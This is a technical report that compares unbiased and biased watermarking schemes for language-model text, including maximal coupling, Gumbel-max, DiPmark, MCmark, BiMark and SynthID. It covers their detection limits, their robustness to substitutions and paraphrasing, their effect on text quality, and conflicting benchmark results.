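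Li and colleagues proved that 2p + q = 1 is also the detection limit for the Gumbel-max watermark, and that nearly all detectors that add up scores fail beyond p + q = ½. But their q describes the probability of the most likely token, while for the coupling it describes the green mass. Since the green mass can be close to 1 even when several tokens are plausible, the same text can have a larger q under the coupling. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) shows that no test for OpenAI's textGrain watermark succeeds beyond p + q = ½, so a sum test is already optimal.

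Li and colleagues also proposed a family of detectors, called Tr-GoF, that includes higher criticism as a special case. They tested it on 400-token texts generated with the Gumbel-max watermark by OPT-1.3B, a small language model. At a very low temperature, which makes the model's choices more predictable, sum-based detectors missed about 60% of marked texts and the best Tr-GoF version missed about 30%. At higher temperatures, the two kinds performed about equally well. The Tr-GoF versions that did best on predictable text resemble higher criticism but have shorter tails. One of these might also narrow the gap to the sum test for the coupling scheme, but Xie and colleagues tried only higher criticism. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025), eight tests that compare the whole distribution of scores matched or beat existing detectors on three watermarks,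 which supports the broader approach.

### Edits when the key depends on context

The theorems hold in the limit as text length grows, and they give no error rate for a text of 300 tokens. They also cover only token substitutions by someone without the key. The proofs assume that the provider draws a list and a coin for each position in advance, so replacing a token destroys only that token's signal. Inserting or deleting a token, which the theorems don't cover, would shift every later position.

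In the practical scheme, where the coin depends on the context, a token keeps its signal only if the token and its entire context are intact, as Li and colleagues explain for Gumbel-max. If someone replaces a share r of the tokens at random, the surviving share is about

ε = (1 − r)^(k+1).

The table shows this share and the factor by which the text must grow, 1/ε², to restore the original expected z-score.

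| Tokens replaced | Surviving share, k = 2 | Length needed | Surviving share, k = 4 | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 1.4 times | 77% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 73% | 1.9 times | 59% | 2.9 times |
| 30% | 34% | 8.5 times | 17% | 35 times |

Clustered edits do less damage than scattered ones. Rewriting 100 consecutive tokens destroys the signal in those tokens and the next k, whereas each of 100 scattered replacements can destroy it at k + 1 positions. The detector can also handle insertions and deletions, because it recovers the right coins once it has k original tokens in a row.

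Li and colleagues measured the largest share of a poem's tokens they could change with such edits before the detector stopped flagging the text, again for Gumbel-max and OPT-1.3B. When the model recited existing poems, the Tr-GoF version closest to higher criticism tolerated substitutions of 39% on average, insertions of 46% and deletions of 43%. Aaronson's sum-based detector was within two percentage points of these figures in each case.

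An editor who has the key can reduce detection much more with the same number of edits. In another test by Li and colleagues, with 400-token texts and a 1% false positive rate, an existing detector caught 87.8% of unedited Gumbel-max texts. Replacing a random 5% of tokens with synonyms reduced this to 64.7%. When the editor used the key to find and replace the 5% of tokens with the strongest signal, the detector caught only 30.2%.

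## Tests of text quality, detection and robustness, 2024 to 2026

The watermark's strength in real text depends on how the model splits its probability between green and red tokens at each step, and that split has to be measured. Xie and colleagues watermarked answers from Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion). Each model answered 200 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for plain explanations, and 200 financial questions from FinQA. The detector scored between 300 and 415 tokens per answer on average.

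Xie and colleagues compared maximal coupling with Gumbel-max, DiPmark at α = 0.45 and the soft green list at δ = 1, using contexts of two and four tokens. An appendix adds the soft green list at δ = 2. All the samplers used repeated context masking, and the detectors' thresholds allowed a false positive rate of at most 1%. To simulate editing, they replaced each token with 10% probability.

### Detection before and after random edits

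The first figure in each cell of the table is for Phi-3-mini on FinQA with k = 2. The figure in brackets is the average, calculated for this report, over all eight combinations of model, question set and context length. A higher similarity score means that a watermarked answer is closer in meaning to an unwatermarked answer from the same model.

| Scheme | Similarity | Detected before edits | Detected after 10% substitution |
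|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal coupling | 0.796 (0.766) | 97.5% (98.0%) | 87.0% (90.5%) |
| Gumbel-max | 0.768 (0.753) | 95.0% (98.6%) | 94.5% (98.5%) |
| DiPmark, α = 0.45 | 0.798 (0.761) | 92.5% (96.6%) | 81.5% (83.8%) |
| Soft green list, δ = 1 | 0.817 (0.767) | 65.5% (83.6%) | 35.0% (54.6%) |
| Soft green list, δ = 2 | 0.800 (0.751) | 97.0% (98.8%) | 88.5% (95.2%) |

With 200 answers per setting, a detection rate of 87% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. In one setting, the coupling's lead of 5.5 points over DiPmark after substitution has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But the coupling led after substitution in all eight settings, and its average lead of 6.7 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a standard error of roughly 1.2 points if we treat the answers as independent. Before edits, both schemes detect nearly all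 watermarked answers, and the lead is only 1.4 points.

According to the abstract, the new method "outperforms prior techniques by preserving text quality while maintaining high detectability". On detection alone, it did outperform DiPmark and the soft list at δ = 1. Gumbel-max was ahead of it after substitution in all eight settings, as expected, because the coupling's detector can use only a token's colour. The soft list at δ = 2 was also ahead after substitution in all eight settings, by 4.7 points on average. The main comparison therefore used a rather weak version of the biased watermark, and the case for the coupling must depend on text quality.

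A provider's choice between context lengths of k = 2 and k = 4 made little difference to the coupling's detection rate after 10% substitution, which was about 90% with either. The shorter context should have an advantage, since 73% of the signal is expected to survive with k = 2 and 59% with k = 4. Masking probably offset most of that advantage, because it skipped the watermark at 18% of steps with k = 2 and at only 4% with k = 4.

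After substitution, higher criticism detected the watermark in 76% of answers on average, compared with 90.5% for the sum test, in line with the simulations for texts of this length. On Llama, Xie and colleagues also tried a detector that uses only the largest coin value, which detected the watermark in between 26% and 40% of unedited answers. A single near-certain token can have a coin close to 1, which is enough to hide the watermark from such a test.

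### Text quality

The similarity scores are hard to interpret because Xie and colleagues don't report how much two unwatermarked answers to the same question differ. When used with masking, Gumbel-max, DiPmark and the coupling should in theory have the same average score over keys as a second unwatermarked answer.

The version with a single permanent green list should score the same as the version with changing lists, but their average similarity differed by up to 0.016 in a given setting, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The gap between the coupling and DiPmark was never larger than about 0.010, so the experiment gives no reason to think that either preserves meaning better. Gumbel-max scored below the coupling in all eight settings, by up to 0.028, and that difference is harder to attribute to noise.

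The biased soft list at δ = 1 had higher similarity scores than the coupling in three of the four FinQA settings, which would be strange if similarity mainly measured bias. The result would make more sense if the answers shared one key, because common contexts would then get the same pseudorandom numbers in every answer and the distortions would not fully average out. The Phi-3 scores on FinQA roughly follow the schemes' single-step distortion under one key, which is smallest for the soft list and largest for Gumbel-max. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment did not vary the key separately.

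Gumbel-max differs more clearly from the other methods in repetition, which Xie and colleagues measured as the share of steps at which the sampler reached a context it had already used. On Llama with k = 2, this share was about 25% for Gumbel-max, 20% to 21% for the coupling and 19% for the soft list at δ = 1. It was higher for Gumbel-max than for the coupling in all eight settings, though only slightly (4.2% against 4.0%) with Phi-3 on FinQA and k = 4. Xie and colleagues again give no figure for unwatermarked text, and their experiments include no human ratings or measure of whether the answers were correct.

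### A larger model as a "lazy" editor

To simulate someone who edits to improve a text rather than replacing words at random, Xie and colleagues adapted speculative decoding. A small model generated watermarked text, and a larger model without access to the key accepted or replaced each token. Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, edited text from Phi-3-mini, and Llama-3.2-3B edited text from Llama-3.2-1B.

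Let P be the larger model's distribution and Q the small model's distribution once the key has fixed the list and the coin. In ordinary speculative decoding, the larger model accepts a token w with probability min(1, P(w)/Q(w)) and otherwise replaces it from the excess. The output follows P whatever the watermark did to Q, so the signal vanishes. Xie and colleagues therefore made the editor "lazy" by doubling the acceptance probability:

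Pr[accept w] = min(1, 2P(w)/Q(w)).

On Phi-3, the editor rejected 21% to 30% of tokens with Gumbel-max and 11% to 16% with the coupling. The detector then caught 31% to 46% of Gumbel-max texts and 29% to 48% of coupling texts. Detection rates were lower on Llama's FinQA answers, at 21% to 23% for Gumbel-max and 19% to 20% for the coupling.

The lazy editor's decision depends on Q(w), which a human reader never sees, so its rejection rates don't support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that users of the coupling would probably have less editing to do. In the earlier example with cat, dog, bird and fish, if both models agree completely about the probabilities, Gumbel-max gives its chosen token a Q of 1, so the editor accepts dog with probability 0.6 and rejects 27% of tokens overall. With dog and bird green, the coupling spreads Q over two tokens, and the editor rejects only 4.5%. Averaged over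 keys, however, both schemes produce the same words equally often, so a person who judged the words alone would want to change just as many under either.

The same example suggests why detection falls so far. On Phi-3's FinQA answers with k = 2, detection fell to 28.5% when the editor rejected 11.5% of the coupling's tokens, but was still 87% after random replacement of 10%. When the two models agree, the editor rejects only tokens from the less likely list, which carry the strongest signal, and always replaces them with tokens from the other list. If the coin is 0.2 and the editor replaces dog with cat, the token's score goes from 0.2 to 0.8, so the new token counts against the watermark. A random replacement would on average count neither for nor against it.

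### MCmark and BiMark

Later unbiased schemes still divide the vocabulary but try to get more signal from it. MCmark, introduced by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, cuts the vocabulary into l equal segments. At each step the key determines one segment, and the sampler moves as much probability into it as it can while keeping the average over the l possible segments equal to P. The detector, which needs neither the prompt nor the model, counts how many tokens fall in the segment chosen for their step. An unwatermarked token does so with probability 1/l.

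With two segments, MCmark is the same as the two-list scheme of Tsur and colleagues and has only a small advantage over DiPmark. By the formulas of Chen and colleagues, if the green mass is equally likely to take any value, 25% of MCmark's tokens fall outside the chosen half of the vocabulary, compared with 26% for DiPmark at α = 0.4.

More segments help because likely tokens share a segment less often. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, random lists put heads and tails together half the time, and the coupling then gets no signal from that step. With ten segments, they are together only a tenth of the time. Averaged over these cases, the expected z-score for n tokens is about 0.16√n for the coupling's sum test and 0.30√n for MCmark with ten segments. These figures are derived here and apply only to this coin, but they suggest that MCmark may need much less text when one token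 is far more likely than the rest. The benefit is limited because the generated token is less likely to fall in the picked segment as the segments shrink.

*BiMark* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark that can also carry a message, such as the identity of the model. It splits the vocabulary in two and uses a fair coin flip to decide which half gains probability. The two outcomes change the probabilities by equal and opposite amounts, so they cancel on average. Several layers with different splits strengthen the signal. To send a message, the sampler combines each message bit with a pseudorandom bit by exclusive or, which gives 1 when the two bits differ. The result is still a fair flip whatever the message, so the watermark stays unbiased. On short texts, Feng and colleagues report extraction rates up to 30% higher than those of earlier schemes that carry messages.

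Other unbiased watermarks can also be layered. *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* (2025) proposes applying several in sequence, each with its own key, and proves that the combination remains unbiased.

### Repeated prompts in UWBench

In *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a provider keeps one key and receives the same prompt many times. They built UWBench, a benchmark for unbiased watermarks that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. The benchmark doesn't include the maximal-coupling scheme, but the paper's central theorem applies to that scheme.

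By the theorem, no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when users repeat a prompt under a fixed key. A detectable watermark must change the distribution of answers under some keys. For such a key, the overlap B between the original and watermarked distributions, measured as the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all possible answers x, is less than 1. For m independent answers the overlap is B^m, and the total variation distance is at least 1 − B^m. This bound tends to 1 as m grows, so anyone who collects enough answers can tell the two models apart.

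The coupling makes the watermark detectable quickly when the model has several plausible next words. In the animal example, a coin of 0.2 allows only dog and bird. An unwatermarked model would produce one of those two words five times in a row with a probability of 0.45^5, or about 2%.

The proof assumes that the answers are independent once the key is fixed, so it doesn't cover a sampler that keeps its record of used contexts from one answer to the next. But such a sampler leaves more and more of the later answers unmarked. The theorem also concerns only exact equality of distributions. The scheme of Christ and colleagues changes the distribution under a fixed key, but no efficient test can detect the change.

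Wu, Cui and colleagues measured the shift in summaries and translations in two ways. With one summary for each of 1,000 articles, the average perplexity was 6.39 without a watermark. As expected from unbiasedness, it stayed close to that with MCmark at ten segments (6.39), SynthID (6.37) and DiPmark at α = 0.4 (6.53), while the soft list raised it to 6.85 at δ = 1 and 8.37 at δ = 2.

They then generated 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts and compared each prompt's average scores with the unwatermarked model's. The perplexity gap was 0.25 for MCmark, 0.41 for the soft list at δ = 1, 0.83 for SynthID and 1.94 for the soft list at δ = 2. Two unwatermarked models differed by 0.18, and DiPmark's gap was about the same. With only ten prompts, the smaller differences mean little. But SynthID shifted more than the soft list at δ = 1 on all five quality measures, so an unbiased watermark can change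 the answers to a particular prompt more than a mildly biased one.

### Conflicting results on robustness

UWBench tested detection with Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, using texts of around 500 tokens and a context of two tokens. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. DIPPER is a language model built to rewrite text without changing its meaning.

| Scheme | Before edits | 10% replaced | 30% replaced | DIPPER |
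|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCmark, 10 segments | 97.1% | 96.1% | 39.3% | 5.1% |
| SynthID | 97.3% | 26.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Soft green list, δ = 2 | 96.6% | 91.7% | 62.1% | 1.4% |
| Soft green list, δ = 1 | 79.0% | 38.8% | 14.9% | 0.2% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.4 | 74.1% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Paraphrasing defeats every scheme in the table. Of the watermarks in UWBench, only Unigram, which uses a permanent green list, remained substantially detectable, with 59% detected at δ = 2. The coupling would probably do no better than the others, because its coins always depend on the context.

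Wu, Cui and colleagues prefer random replacement as a test because the detectors' p-values vary about four times as much after paraphrasing with DIPPER. This variation may show that the paraphrasing worked rather than that the test is faulty, since p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 once a watermark is gone.

UWBench's results after 10% replacement contradict those of Xie and colleagues. In UWBench the soft list at δ = 1 beat DiPmark by 39% to 21%, whereas Xie and colleagues found DiPmark ahead by 84% to 55% on average. The results also conflict on unedited text, where the soft list led by five points in UWBench and DiPmark led by thirteen in the tests by Xie and colleagues. On Llama 2, Chen and colleagues found the two methods about level before edits, at 87% and 88%.

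Some differences between the setups can be ruled out as the main cause. Xie and colleagues used a slightly larger α, but γ-reweight, which is DiPmark at α = 0.5, reached only 27% in UWBench after the same edits. UWBench's texts were longer, which should have helped. Both studies included two-token contexts and used small models, some from the same families. The remaining possible causes are the prompts, the detectors' thresholds and the treatment of repeated phrases. Xie and colleagues used questions as prompts and calculated p-values from the exact distribution for unmarked text, counting each repeated sequence once. UWBench mostly used other kinds of prompt, such as continuing a web page, and a separate theoretical threshold for each detector. Neither study varied these choices one at a time.

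The edits alone probably don't explain SynthID's low detection rate in UWBench. Replacing 10% of tokens should remove about 27% of the signal from any scheme with a two-token context. SynthID's median p-value before edits was about 6 in a million, a z-score of 4.4. Losing 27% of that leaves 3.2, still well above the 2.3 needed at a 1% false positive rate, so more than half the texts should remain detectable. UWBench reports that only 26% did, while MCmark, which started from almost the same detection rate, hardly declined. The paper doesn't give a detection rate before editing for the texts it edited, so they may have carried a weaker signal from the start. Until someone runs the detectors on the same texts before and after editing, UWBench's robustness ranking is a poor guide to how the coupling would compare.
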